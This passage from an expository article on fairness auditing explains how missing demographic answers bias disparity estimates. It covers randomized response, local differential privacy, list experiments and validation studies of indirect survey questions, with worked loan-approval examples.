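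Many forms now offer "prefer not to respond" as an answer, which separates people who refuse from people who overlook the question. Miller and Bacigalupa Albaum (2025), in *'I Prefer Not to Respond' Survey Responses*, note that survey guides recommend the option although few researchers have tested its effects. They found that among about 240,000 US students, 3.0% chose it for race, 4.3% for sexual orientation and 4.8% for disability, but only 0.2% chose it for all five questions that offered it. In *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System*, 2.5% of participants chose a similar option for race and 5.1% for ethnicity. Everyone in both studies saw the option, so we can't tell from these figures how many people would have answered without it.

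The students who declined differed slightly from the rest. Among first-year students, 16.3% of those with mostly C grades or lower declined at least one question, compared with 11.1% of those with mostly A grades. Students who didn't plan to return also declined more often. These relationships are weak, but they could matter if a university audited a model that predicts who will drop out. Refusal and the model's predictions would then both be related to grades, which could distort a complete-case analysis.

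### A citizenship question on the census

An auditor who asks a sensitive question can also lose answers to other questions. In 2019 the US Census Bureau sent a test census to 480,000 housing units and included a citizenship question for half of them. The overall response rate was 52.0% without the question and 51.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier analysis that grouped the addresses by type of neighbourhood found no drop larger than 1.3 percentage points.

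Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, studied households instead of neighbourhoods. They linked the addresses to tax, Social Security and other government records, which gave them information about both the households that responded and those that didn't. Some of these households included a person with an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the tax authority issues to people who must pay taxes but can't get a Social Security number.

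| Household | Responded without the question | Responded with it | Quit the online form without the question | Quit the online form with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 51.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Everyone US-born, white and non-Hispanic | 70.4% | 69.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| At least one noncitizen | 42.3% | 40.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| At least one ITIN holder | 27.5% | 24.4% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

The question cut responses from households with an ITIN holder by about one-ninth. These households made up only 2.4% of the sample, so the drop barely changed the average. When they responded online, the average number of people they counted but gave no details about doubled, from 0.12 to 0.24. The true effect on the most worried people may be larger, because the linked records didn't cover people with neither an ITIN nor a Social Security number.

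A company that tests a new question by tracking only the overall completion rate could miss a loss like this. It would need to check completion separately for the people most likely to object, which is difficult when it doesn't know which group each person belongs to.

### Job seekers and bias monitoring

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) asked about AI bias directly. The study recruited 833 job seekers in Europe through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and analysed the answers of 795. Participants imagined donating data such as their gender and ethnicity so that someone could check an automated hiring system for bias. Every version of the scheme anonymized and encrypted the data, and some also split it between organizations so that none could read it alone.

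The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment, a method from marketing research that infers what people care about from their choices between complete packages. Each participant made five choices, each between two versions of the scheme and "none of these". The versions varied in seven ways:

- the purpose of the monitoring
- the payment, which was nothing, a $1 gift card or a $5 gift card
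- the privacy protection
- who stored the data
- which data the scheme collected
- who ran the monitoring
- whether the data would only test the hiring system or also help develop it

The analysis gives each version a score V for its attractiveness, and assumes that the probability of choosing version j is

P(j) = exp(V_j) / Σ exp(V_k),

where the sum runs over all the options in that choice. Each feature contributes to the score. A feature's importance is the difference between the contributions of its best and worst levels, divided by the total of these differences for all seven features. For example, if a $5 card adds 2 points compared with no payment, and the seven differences total 8 points, the importance of payment is 25%.

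Participants also ranked the seven features directly, and the results were very different.

| Feature | Importance in choices | Importance in direct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 23.6% | 7.8% |
| Purpose of the monitoring | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Privacy protection | 15.1% | 19.1% |
| Data collected | 10.8% | 17.6% |

Payment came last when people ranked the factors but first when they made choices, followed by who stored the data (20.3%). He and colleagues suggest that people worry about privacy in the abstract but focus more on the benefits once they see specific safeguards.

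The reversal could also be due to the experiment's design, because an attribute's importance in a conjoint experiment depends on how far apart its options are. Payment ranged from nothing to $5, while both privacy options included anonymization and encryption and differed only in whether the scheme also split the data. Privacy might well have come first if one option had left the data unprotected. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that people care less about privacy than they claim.

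Participants then rated each option on a seven-point scale, which He and colleagues converted to a score from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The average was 40 for no payment, 59 for a $1 card and 80 for a $5 card. These scores are average ratings, not the percentages of people who would take part. Research centres scored 77 as holders of the data, compared with 57 for commercial companies. Auditors need outcomes as well as group labels, and asking for more data did not reduce acceptance. Demographic data alone scored 67, while adding qualifications and hiring decisions raised the score to 75.

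Non-white participants were more accepting of commercial companies as data holders than white participants (61 against 54). People who join a paid survey panel have already shown that they are fairly comfortable answering questions, which may explain why this result seems at odds with the Medicare surveys, in which Black respondents skipped the race question more often. The $5 card appealed more to people under 45 than to older people (81 against 74), and more to men than to other participants (82 against 78). He and colleagues found no significant difference in its appeal between white and non-white participants.

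### From intentions to real disclosure

Nobody in this experiment gave their ethnicity to an employer, and all the participants were already being paid €2 to answer questions. Stated intentions can be badly wrong. Before the test of the citizenship question, one survey suggested that asking it would make undocumented immigrants 55 percentage points less likely to take part in the census. In the test, participation fell by about 3 points among households with an ITIN holder, the closest group that Brown and Heggeness could identify.

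Stated intentions can also understate the effect of payment. He et al. cite a study of thousands of US Amazon users by Berke et al., in which money affected real data sharing more than hypothetical sharing. They also cite a study by Silber et al., in which 24% of people shared their Twitter data and 6% shared data from health apps. Those rates are far below the 89% who told Wang et al. that they would donate medical records to a non-profit, although the requests differed.

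These tests are more realistic, but sharing data with researchers is still different from stating your race to a company that is about to decide on your loan. In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues (2010) paired hypothetical scenarios with a mail survey that measured who actually took part. A company such as a lender could copy this design by showing applicants different versions of its race question at random and counting the answers to each. Wang and colleagues note that such field checks are rare.

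### More answers can make the estimate worse

Even a real increase in disclosure reduces bias only if the right people start answering. In the 10,000-applicant example, 800 members of group B declined to state their group. The model approved 600 of them and denied 200. Suppose the lender offers a gift card that persuades some of these 800 to answer but changes nothing in group A. The true gap in approval rates is 20 points.

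| Group B members who change their minds | Group B disclosure rate | Group B measured approval rate | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| 300 approved, 100 denied | 80% | 56.3% | 23.8 points |
| 200 approved, 200 denied | 80% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| 100 approved, 200 denied | 75% | 46.7% | 33.3 points |

The last case is quite plausible. If the approved applicants who decline to answer are mostly better-off people who guard their privacy, a $5 card may do little to persuade them, while poorer applicants accept it. Disclosure in group B then rises from 60% to 75%, and the measured gap moves further from the truth.

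Even then, the 300 extra labels narrow the bounds, raising the smallest possible gap from 0.8 to 8.6 points and lowering the largest from 44.5 to 40.6. Each new answer, if true, rules out some of the possible combinations of missing labels. Paying for more answers may therefore leave auditors worse off if they report only the complete-case estimate, but not if they report the bounds.

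## How randomized response and list experiments work

A company that asks for someone's race learns the answer, whatever it promises or pays them. Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, avoids this. Respondents scramble their answers with a chance device before giving them, so the company can estimate how many people belong to a group without learning whether any one of them does. A list experiment hides the answer by having people report only how many items on a list apply to them. Both methods produce noisy data, but the auditor knows enough about the noise to remove its effect on average.

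### Warner's design

Suppose a lender wants to know what share of its applicants belong to group B. Warner's procedure goes as follows.

1. The lender gives each applicant a spinner that lands on "B" with probability p, say 0.75, and on "A" the rest of the time.
2. The applicant spins it in private.
3. The applicant says "yes" if the spinner shows their own group and "no" if it doesn't, without revealing where it landed.

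Members of group B therefore say yes with probability 0.75, and members of group A with probability 0.25. If π is the share of applicants in group B, the probability of a yes is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

The lender chose p, and it can estimate λ by the share of applicants who said yes, written λ̂. Solving for π gives the estimator

π̂ = (λ̂ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

In the 10,000-applicant example, group B has 2,000 members, so about 1,500 of them and 2,000 members of group A will say yes, or 35% of applicants. The formula (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 then gives the correct share, 20%. The method doesn't work with p = 0.5, because members of both groups would say yes half the time and their answers would contain no information about group membership.

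The variance follows from the fact that the number of yeses is binomial. The share λ̂ has variance λ(1 − λ)/n, and dividing an estimate by 2p − 1 divides its variance by the square of that number:

Var(π̂) = λ(1 − λ) / [n(2p − 1)²] = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / [n(2p − 1)²].

*A Concise Theory of Randomized Response Techniques for Privacy and Confidentiality Protection* (Nayak, Adeshiyan and Zhang, 2016) splits the variance the same way for any number of groups. The term π(1 − π)/n is the ordinary sampling variance of a direct question, and the spinner adds the rest. With 10,000 applicants and p = 0.75, the spinner raises the standard error from 0.40 to 0.95 percentage points.

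The spinner adds the same variance however small the group is, so estimates of rare attributes lose the most precision. If 2% of the applicants had a particular disability, the standard error of the estimated share would be 0.14 percentage points with a direct question and 0.88 with Warner's spinner.

### Dice, harmless questions and birthdays

Later designs apply the same principle with different randomizing devices. In the forced-response design, the respondent throws two dice in private, then answers yes if the total is 2, 3 or 4, no if it is 11 or 12, and truthfully otherwise. The probability of a yes is then 1/6 + (3/4)π, which the analyst can again solve for π. Van der Heijden, Frank and colleagues, in *Some regression procedures for randomized response data*, describe a survey that used questions of this kind to ask 1,760 people in the Netherlands about breaking disability benefit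 rules. An estimated 3% had hidden a doctor's opinion that their symptoms had eased (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 5.2%).

The unrelated-question design uses the device to choose between the sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether the respondent was born in January, February or March. The analyst needs to know what share of people would say yes to the harmless question.

The crosswise design needs no randomizing device. The respondent reads two statements, for example "I belong to group B" and "my mother was born in January, February or March", and reports whether exactly one of them is true. About a quarter of mothers were born in those months, so members of group B report "exactly one" with probability 0.75 and members of group A with probability 0.25. Warner's spinner gives the same probabilities, and *When to Protect* notes that the crosswise model is mathematically identical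 to one version of randomized response.

Nayak and colleagues argue that analysts should compare designs only by these probabilities, regardless of whether they come from cards, dice or birthdays. Respondents may well care about the source, since a spinner supplied by the lender could look rigged, unlike a mother's birthday. All of these estimators are also wrong if people disobey the instructions, which validation studies can test.

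### How much one answer reveals

Computer scientists measure this kind of protection with local differential privacy. Karmakar and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data*, give the standard definition. A randomizing procedure M has ε-local differential privacy if, for any two true values x and x′ and any answer y,

P(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) = y).

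No answer is more than e^ε times as likely from one kind of person as from another, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

This definition leads directly to the general form of randomized response for k groups. The respondent gives the true group with some probability and each of the other k − 1 groups with a smaller, equal probability. To use the full privacy allowance, the larger probability should be exactly e^ε times the smaller. Since all k probabilities must add up to 1, the respondent keeps the truth with probability

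e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

With two groups and ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), this probability is 3/4, the same as for the spinner above. Two coin flips can give the same probability. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) describes a question about gender in which participants flip a coin and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "female" for heads and "male" for tails.

The guarantee holds whatever else the lender knows. At ε = ln 3, one answer can multiply the odds that someone belongs to group B by at most 3. If the lender knows only that 20% of applicants are in B, an answer pointing to B raises that probability to 43%. If the applicant's surname had already raised the probability to 50%, the same answer raises it to 75%. Asking the same person again with a fresh spin weakens the protection, because two answers pointing to B multiply the odds by 9.

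Adding more groups increases the noise. With six racial groups and the same ε, people would report their true group only 37.5% of the time. *Alpha and Prejudice* suggests reducing race to two categories, such as Black and non-Black, when the auditor knows which group needs protection. This limits the noise, but the auditor can't measure bias against any other specific group.

Epsilon can also be a poor measure of how much an embarrassing answer reveals. Karmakar and Ghosh examined an online survey about cheating on tax returns that forced answers with the same probabilities as the Dutch dice. They calculated an ε of 2.30, which they thought rather high. That value comes from the innocent answer, "no", which is ten times as likely from an honest taxpayer as from a cheat. A "yes" is only 5.5 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer.

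If only one answer is embarrassing, an asymmetric design works better. Nayak and colleagues cite a theorem for this case, with privacy measured by how strongly each answer points to the stigmatized group. By that measure, any design that lets some members of the group say no is inferior to some other design. Suppose members of group B always say yes and members of group A do so a third of the time. A yes is still three times as likely from B, but the standard error for the group's share falls from 0.95 to 0.75 points. However, a "no" now proves that someone is not in B, so ε is infinite. That may be acceptable for a question about drug use, but it is harder to defend for race or religion, which people in any group may want to keep private.

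### Recovering the gap between groups

An audit needs each group's approval rate as well as its size. Suppose all 10,000 applicants answer the randomized question, including the 1,600 who refused the direct one, and each gives their true group with probability 0.75. The lender links these answers to its model's decisions.

| Reported group | Approved | Denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,100 | 1,400 | 78.5% |
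| B | 2,500 | 1,000 | 71.4% |

The raw gap is 7.0 points, about a third of the true 20. It shrinks because 2,000 of the 3,500 people who report group B actually belong to the much larger group A.

The auditor can undo this by applying Warner's estimator separately to approved and denied applicants. There are 7,600 approved applicants. If none were in B, a quarter of them, 1,900, would report B by chance. The actual count is 2,500, so an estimated (2,500 − 1,900) / 0.5 = 1,200 approved applicants are in B. Among the 2,400 denied applicants, the same calculation gives (1,000 − 600) / 0.5 = 800. Group B's approval rate is therefore 1,200 / 2,000 = 60%, group A's is 6,400 / 8,000 = 80%, and the gap is 20 points again.

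This works because the device scrambles the answers of approved and denied applicants in the same way. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) points out that randomized response flips each label independently, with a publicly known probability, so the errors are unrelated to approval by design. When an auditor guesses race from surnames instead, the errors may differ between approved and denied applicants.

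The correction costs precision. If we treat the 10,000 applicants as a sample, direct and truthful answers from all of them would give the gap a variance of 1.4/10,000. Randomization adds to this. Moving one approved applicant from A to B changes the estimated gap by 2.25/10,000, and moving one denied applicant changes it by 4/10,000 in the other direction. The average of the squares, with the constant 10,000 set aside, is 0.76 × 2.25² + 0.24 × 4² = 7.69. Multiplying by p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)², which is 0.75 here, gives

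Var(gap) ≈ (1.4 + 0.75 × 7.69) / 10,000 = 7.17 / 10,000.

The corrected gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 for direct answers, and a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 25 points. An auditor who forgot the correction would report a gap of 7.0 points with a standard error of 0.9, which is wrong but looks more precise.

The same calculation for other values of ε shows how quickly the cost rises.

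| ε | Probability of a true answer | Raw gap | Standard error of corrected gap | Applicants needed to match 10,000 direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0.90 | 13.3 points | 1.6 points | 17,700 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 7.0 points | 2.7 points | 51,200 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 2.6 points | 6.9 points | 339,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.6 points | 27.7 points | 5.5 million |

Karmakar and Ghosh report that ε usually ranges from 0.001 to 1 for estimating averages and frequencies. At the lower end of that range, even a large bank could not measure a 20-point disparity. They recommend setting the largest acceptable ε first, then choosing a design and sample size that give enough statistical power. A lender with a fixed number of applicants may find that no design satisfies both requirements.

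With more than two groups, the auditor writes the known probabilities as a matrix and multiplies the reported shares by its inverse. The estimated shares are right on average but can be impossible in a particular sample, as *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* (2026) notes. For example, with six groups and ε = ln 3, the estimated share of a group that makes up 2% of 1,000 applicants has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points and will be negative about a third of the time. Van der Heijden and colleagues explain that maximum likelihood would put the estimate at zero in those cases, because it allows only possible values. This doesn't help an audit, because the auditor can't calculate an approval rate for a group with an estimated zero members.

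Sometimes the outcome is private too. In federated learning, a model trains on data that stay on people's phones, and the company may not know how well the model performs for each user. *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (2022) proposes that each phone randomize its owner's group and add noise to its performance figure. A phone assigned to the wrong group sends zero plus noise, so on average it adds nothing to that group's total. Dividing the total by the group's size and by the probability of reporting the true group gives an estimate of the group's average performance.

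### Who adds the noise

A company can also collect true answers and randomly change some of them afterwards. Statistical agencies call this post-randomization and use it to protect records before releasing them. When the probabilities of changing an answer are fixed in advance, the mathematics is the same as for randomized response. But Nayak and colleagues separate the two methods because randomized response hides the truth even from the interviewer, while post-randomization hides it only from people who see the data later. Agencies also rarely publish the probabilities they used, and an outside auditor can't correct for the noise without them.

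Some applicants who would otherwise decline to state their race may answer if they control the randomizing device themselves, but noise that the company adds later can't recover missing answers. If the lender in the example scrambled the 8,400 labels it already had and then corrected for the noise, it would give more privacy to the applicants who had answered. It would still get the complete-case gap of 30 points, but with a standard error of 4.0 instead of 1.5.

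It might be better to ask everyone directly and offer the spinner only to those who decline. If all 1,600 of them accepted, the estimate would again be correct on average, and its standard error would be 1.5 points instead of the 2.7 when everyone uses the spinner. *When to Protect* also combines protected and direct answers, though it puts the protected question first. This arrangement protects the decliners less, because half of them belong to group B. Once the lender has worked this out, an answer pointing to B means a 75% chance that the person is in B, compared with 43% when all applicants use the spinner.

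### List experiments

Some people may find spinners and dice confusing or suspicious, but a list experiment only requires them to count. *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (Blair and Imai, 2012) illustrates the method with a 1991 US survey that measured racial prejudice. Interviewers read a random half of respondents a list of three things that might upset people: a higher petrol tax, athletes' million-dollar salaries and pollution by large companies. The other half heard the same list plus a fourth item, a Black family moving in next door. Everyone said how many of the items upset them, but not which.

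Since chance decided who heard the longer list, the two halves should be upset by the same number of the original items on average. The estimated share of people upset by the sensitive item is then the difference in means,

τ̂ = (average count with the sensitive item) − (average count without it).

Imai, Park and Greene's *Using the Predicted Responses from List Experiments as Explanatory Variables* gives the full counts from a survey after Mexico's 2012 election. The three ordinary items were seeing a candidate on the television news, attending a campaign event and talking about politics. The sensitive item was exchanging one's vote for a gift, favour or service.

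| Number of activities | Three-item list | Four-item list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 39 |
| 1 | 256 | 208 |
| 2 | 197 | 197 |
| 3 | 73 | 89 |
| 4 | – | 28 |
| Average | 1.555 | 1.749 |

The difference is 0.194, so an estimated 19.4% had sold their votes. Imai and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 18.1% to 20.7%, but that can't be right, because the counts give a standard error of 5.3 points and an interval from about 9% to 30%. Answers to the ordinary items vary a great deal from person to person, and all of that variation adds noise to the estimate. In the prejudice survey, Blair and Imai report a standard error of 5.0 points, compared with 0.7 for a direct question with the same estimate and sample size. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 50 times as many people.

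The difference in means is unbiased under two assumptions. The first, which Blair and Imai call "no design effect", is that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how many of the ordinary items people count. This could fail if a shocking item made the others seem trivial. The second is that people count the sensitive item when it applies to them.

The data can sometimes reveal a violation. Adding an item to the list should never make a count of zero more common, but in Mexico zeros rose from 5.9% to 7.0%. This gives an impossible estimate that about minus 1% of respondents had sold their votes and done nothing else on the list. Blair and Imai developed a test for whether such results are larger than chance would produce. For the Mexican data the p-value was 0.27, so the rise could easily be chance, though Imai and colleagues acknowledge that the test may lack power.

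People also lose their protection at the ends of the scale. By answering "four," 28 Mexicans each admitted to selling their votes. Others who had done all four things may have said "three" to avoid admitting it, which would make the estimate too low. This problem could affect about 13% of respondents, the share of those with the short list who had done all three ordinary activities. At the other end, if hardly anyone would say yes to the ordinary items, a count of one points to the sensitive item. A lender that wanted to ask about disability this way should avoid ordinary items that nearly everyone, or nearly no one, shares.

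### From two lists to a disparity

A list experiment yields the share of a population with an attribute, not anyone's label. To get a disparity, the auditor can analyse it separately among approved and denied applicants and turn the results round with Bayes' rule:

P(approved | B) = P(B | approved) × P(approved) / P(B).

In the 10,000-applicant example, group B makes up 15.8% of approved applicants and 33.3% of denied ones. The model approved 76% of all applicants, so group B's share of all applicants is 0.158 × 0.76 + 0.333 × 0.24 = 0.20. Its approval rate is therefore 0.158 × 0.76 / 0.20 = 60%. The same steps give 80% for group A.

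The precision of a list experiment depends on how much the ordinary items vary. Suppose counts on the short list have a variance of 0.63, as they did in Mexico, and the sensitive item is unrelated to the others. With half the applicants on each list, the share in group B has a standard error of 1.9 points among approved applicants and 3.5 among denied ones. The standard error of the gap is 4.7 points, four times that of a direct question, and the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 29 points. The lender would need about 16 times as many applicants to match the precision of the direct question. Randomized response at ε = ln 3 has a standard error of 2.7 points.

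Applicants should give their count before they learn the lender's decision, because being turned down may change how they answer. Any such change would look like a difference in group membership between approved and denied applicants.

### Comparing similar applicants

An auditor may want to compare approval rates among applicants with similar incomes, rather than the raw rates compared so far. This normally means running a regression with group membership and income as explanatory variables, but an indirect question doesn't reveal which group each applicant belongs to.

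Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, developed regression methods for randomized answers, and their software, *rr*, can use such an answer as an explanatory variable in a logistic regression. The idea is to average over the groups that a person might belong to:

P(decision | answer, income) = Σ P(decision | group, income) × P(group | answer, income).

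The known noise probabilities and an estimate of how group membership varies with income determine the second factor. The software then searches for the coefficients that make the observed decisions and answers most likely.

A simpler method is sometimes enough. Van der Heijden and colleagues describe logistic regressions that predict the hidden attribute instead of the outcome, and the odds ratio is the same in either direction. In the example, the odds of approval are 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B, a ratio of 2.67. The odds of belonging to group B are 0.5 among denied applicants and 0.1875 among approved ones, also a ratio of 2.67.

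Imai and colleagues solved the corresponding problem for list experiments. Their improved two-step method predicts each person's attribute from their other characteristics and their own count, then puts the prediction into the regression. Without the count, the prediction would contain almost nothing that the other variables don't already contain, so the regression could barely separate their effects. A more efficient version estimates everything together. It starts with a probability that each person has the attribute, fits the regression with those probabilities as weights, updates them from the fit, and repeats until they settle. In simulations with 1,000 respondents, its typical error for the sensitive attribute's coefficient was less than half that of the two-step method.

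The results can still depend heavily on the model. In the Mexican survey, the regression estimate of the share of vote-sellers was 33.2%, well above the 19.4% from the simple difference. Estimated turnout was also about 32 points lower for vote-sellers, among both strong party supporters and others. When Imai and colleagues dropped two background variables from the model for party supporters, the turnout difference fell to 5.5 points, with an interval from 39 points lower to 21 points higher. An auditor who adjusts for income in this way should report several versions of the model.

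### Using only the size of the group

Some applicants may refuse to attach even a scrambled answer to a loan application. The lender could still estimate how many applicants belong to group B by running an anonymous indirect survey, without linking answers to loan decisions. Knowing the group's exact size would narrow the bounds on the gap, as in the earlier calculation.

However, a survey gives only an estimate. If all 10,000 applicants take part, using the survey's 95% confidence interval to calculate the bounds gives the following results.

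| What the auditor knows about group B's size | Members | Bounds on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the disclosed labels | 1,200 to 2,800 | 0.8 to 44.5 points |
| Estimate from a list experiment | 1,670 to 2,330 | 2.3 to 40.2 points |
| Estimate from randomized response, ε = ln 3 | 1,813 to 2,187 | 4.4 to 35.4 points |
| Exact size | 2,000 | 7.5 to 30.0 points |

The list experiment hardly seems worth using here. Randomized response narrows the range by about 13 points, which is useful if the alternative is reporting the original bounds.

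The survey also has to get answers from the people who decline direct questions. If the same 1,600 applicants ignored it, group B would appear to make up 1,200 of the other 8,400, or 14.3%. Applying that share to all 10,000 applicants would give 1,429 members and bounds of 21.0 to 39.7 points, which exclude the true gap of 20.

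## Do indirect questions get truer answers? Validation studies and meta-analyses

The formulas for randomized response and list experiments work only if people follow the instructions and answer honestly. Survey researchers have tested many times whether they do, mostly with questions about embarrassing or illegal behaviour.

### Why a higher figure can mislead

In most tests, researchers ask one random group a question directly and another indirectly. If the behaviour is embarrassing, they treat the method that finds more of it as more accurate. This "more is better" assumption makes sense if people's only mistake is denying things that are true. But indirect questions are harder to answer, so they can also produce false admissions.

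The crosswise design, in which people report whether their answers to two questions are the same or different, shows the problem clearly. Someone who ticks a box without thinking is equally likely to tick either one. If a share R of respondents do this, and the true share with the attribute is π, the estimate will on average be

(1 − R)π + R/2.

If 5% of people have cheated on their taxes and a fifth of respondents to a crosswise question tick at random, the estimate will be 14%. A researcher who got 5% from a direct question might conclude that the crosswise question had uncovered a lot of hidden cheating, even though the direct answers were right.

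Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, point out that nearly all crosswise studies ask about rare and undesirable behaviour. Honest admissions and random ticks both raise the estimate in these studies, so a higher estimate could come from either. Asking about rare behaviour that people admire, such as giving blood, can separate the two. People tend to overclaim it, so truthful answers should produce a lower estimate than a direct question, while random ticks still produce a higher one.

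Researchers ran five crosswise experiments in a survey of residents of Konstanz, a town in southern Germany. The crosswise estimate for blood donation, one of the topics, was too high. They could not verify in any of the five experiments that the crosswise question had reduced dishonest answers.

Checking answers against known facts is better. Researchers can compare an estimate with an official total, but the two may match only because false denials and false admissions cancel out. To detect both kinds of error, researchers need facts about each respondent, or at least about separate groups of guilty and innocent people.

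### A vote in Mississippi

In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before found only 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted no. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro took advantage of this discrepancy in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, surveying 2,655 people who had voted in 19 counties where the official no vote was 65.3%.

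For the randomized question, people tossed a coin in private and said yes if it landed heads or if they had voted yes. Only people who had voted no and tossed tails should have said no. Of those who answered, 31.6% said no, and doubling this gives an estimated no vote of 63%.

| Method | People asked | Gave no answer | Average error in county estimates of the no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | 19.4% | 23.6 points too low |
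| List experiment | 1,352 | 2.0% | 14.9 points too low |
| Randomized response | 943 | 13.3% | 4.0 points too high |

This is the best result for randomized response among the studies described here, but some people seem not to have followed the procedure. About 8% answered no to a practice question about whether they had voted, although everyone in the sample had. When interviewers asked how the practice toss had landed, 65% of those who replied said heads.

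Some of this accuracy may be luck, because the estimate depends heavily on what those people did next. Rosenfeld and colleagues considered one way in which some people might have skipped the toss, and estimated a no vote of 54.9%, still closer to the truth than the estimate from the direct question. But if 65% also treated the second toss as heads and said yes, as the instructions required, then only 35% of the no voters would have said no, and the estimated no vote would be 31.6 / 0.35, or about 90%.

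The list experiment failed a statistical test of its assumptions (p = 0.003). Rosenfeld and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### Checking guilty and innocent people separately

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, gave people a chance to cheat so that survey answers could be checked against actual behaviour. They analysed 6,152 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one game, players won $2 if they correctly predicted the roll of a die. They kept the prediction in their heads, so nobody could catch them lying. Only a sixth should have won by chance, and the number of extra claims implied that about 25% had cheated. In the other game, where players won by rolling a six and the computer recorded the roll, about 5% cheated.

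The survey then asked participants whether they had reported their result honestly. In the prediction game, the estimated cheating rate was below 5% with the direct question and just over 15% with the crosswise question. Judged by the overall rate alone, the crosswise question did much better.

Almost 30% of cheats admitted cheating when asked the crosswise question, compared with 10% when asked directly, but the crosswise question also counted 10.7% of honest players as cheats. Since about three quarters of players were honest, they contributed roughly 8 points to the estimate and cheats contributed 7.5, so more than half of the apparent cheating was false. In the other game, the direct question gave about the right answer, while the crosswise question overestimated cheating by about 8 points.

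Two other forms of randomized response didn't produce these false admissions, but they were no better than the direct question at getting cheaters to confess. One of them gave a slightly negative estimate of cheating in the game with recorded rolls.

Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, interviewed 552 people in a German city who had been convicted of minor offences. Randomized response did not yield more admissions than direct questions. Experienced interviewers got more valid answers when they asked directly, but less valid ones with randomized response. Since everyone in the sample had a conviction, the study could detect false denials but not false admissions.

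List experiments can also produce both false negatives and false positives. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the "More-is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, describe a study by Kuhn and Vivyan that checked list experiments in New Zealand and London against official records of who had voted. The list format did not get more non-voters to admit they hadn't voted, and it made more voters look like non-voters. The overall turnout estimate still moved closer to the truth because the errors partly cancelled out.

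### Diseases that almost nobody has

Researchers can look for false admissions without records by asking about something that almost nobody has experienced. Wolter and Diekmann report that Höglinger and Diekmann did this in 2017 and got crosswise estimates of 8% for having received a donated organ and 5% for having had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The true figures in that population were close to zero.

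Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test with 2,607 students in Germany and 3,203 members of a Swiss survey panel, adding a question about dengue fever. The average crosswise estimate for the three conditions was 10.7%. List experiments did better, with only one of their six estimates significantly above zero, but that one was 9.6%, for donated organs in the Swiss panel. They also cite another list experiment, which implied that 12% of respondents had received a dinner invitation from the prime minister of Singapore.

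Rushing explains some of the crosswise errors. In the Swiss panel, 58% of respondents spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions. Those who rushed made more false admissions, but rushing made no difference among the students.

The harmless questions also introduced error. One was whether the respondent's mother was born between the 1st and 6th of a month. About 19.7% of people should say yes, but 27.0% of Swiss respondents did when asked directly. Perhaps some didn't know the date and guessed. That difference alone would produce a crosswise estimate of 12% for a disease that nobody has. When Wolter and Diekmann used the observed percentages instead of the theoretical ones, the students' false admissions were no longer statistically significant, and those in the Swiss panel fell but didn't disappear.

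Atsusaka and Stevenson developed a correction for random answers. The survey includes an extra "anchor" question about something whose true frequency is known, such as a condition that nobody has. If random ticking is the only problem, the crosswise estimate for that condition will be R/2. The researcher can then solve for the share of people with the sensitive attribute:

π = (estimate − R/2) / (1 − R).

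For example, if the anchor gives 10.7%, then R is 21.4%, and a raw estimate of 20% for the sensitive attribute becomes 11.8%.

This is much better than asking people whether they ticked at random. Wolter and Diekmann tried that, but fewer than 5% in either survey admitted it for any of the three conditions, and adjusting for their answers barely helped. But the anchor works only if people are equally careless on both questions. It also won't correct for a badly chosen birthday question unless the anchor has the same error.

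### People who refuse to look guilty

Randomized response can also make estimates too low. In the coin-toss design, an innocent person who tosses heads has to say yes to something they didn't do. Some people don't want to, even though the researcher can't infer anything about them from that answer.

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) tested randomized response in nine experiments in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*. It often gave lower estimates than direct questions, and some were negative. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable or the researchers described it as desirable. This suggests that people were worried about looking guilty, since confusion about the instructions should have affected estimates of desirable behaviour too. A small change to the method to address that worry reduced the problem.

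The negative estimates come from the correction for noise. With a truth probability of 0.75, a quarter of group A should report B by chance, and the formula corrects for this. If a member of A always reports A instead, the formula counts that person as minus half a member of B.

*Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response* (Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden, 2024) discusses two ways to adjust for such evasion. The first gives each half of the sample a different randomization probability, which provides a second equation for estimating the share of evaders. The second asks several sensitive questions and models people who say no to all of them. An auditor with only one question about race could use only the first method.

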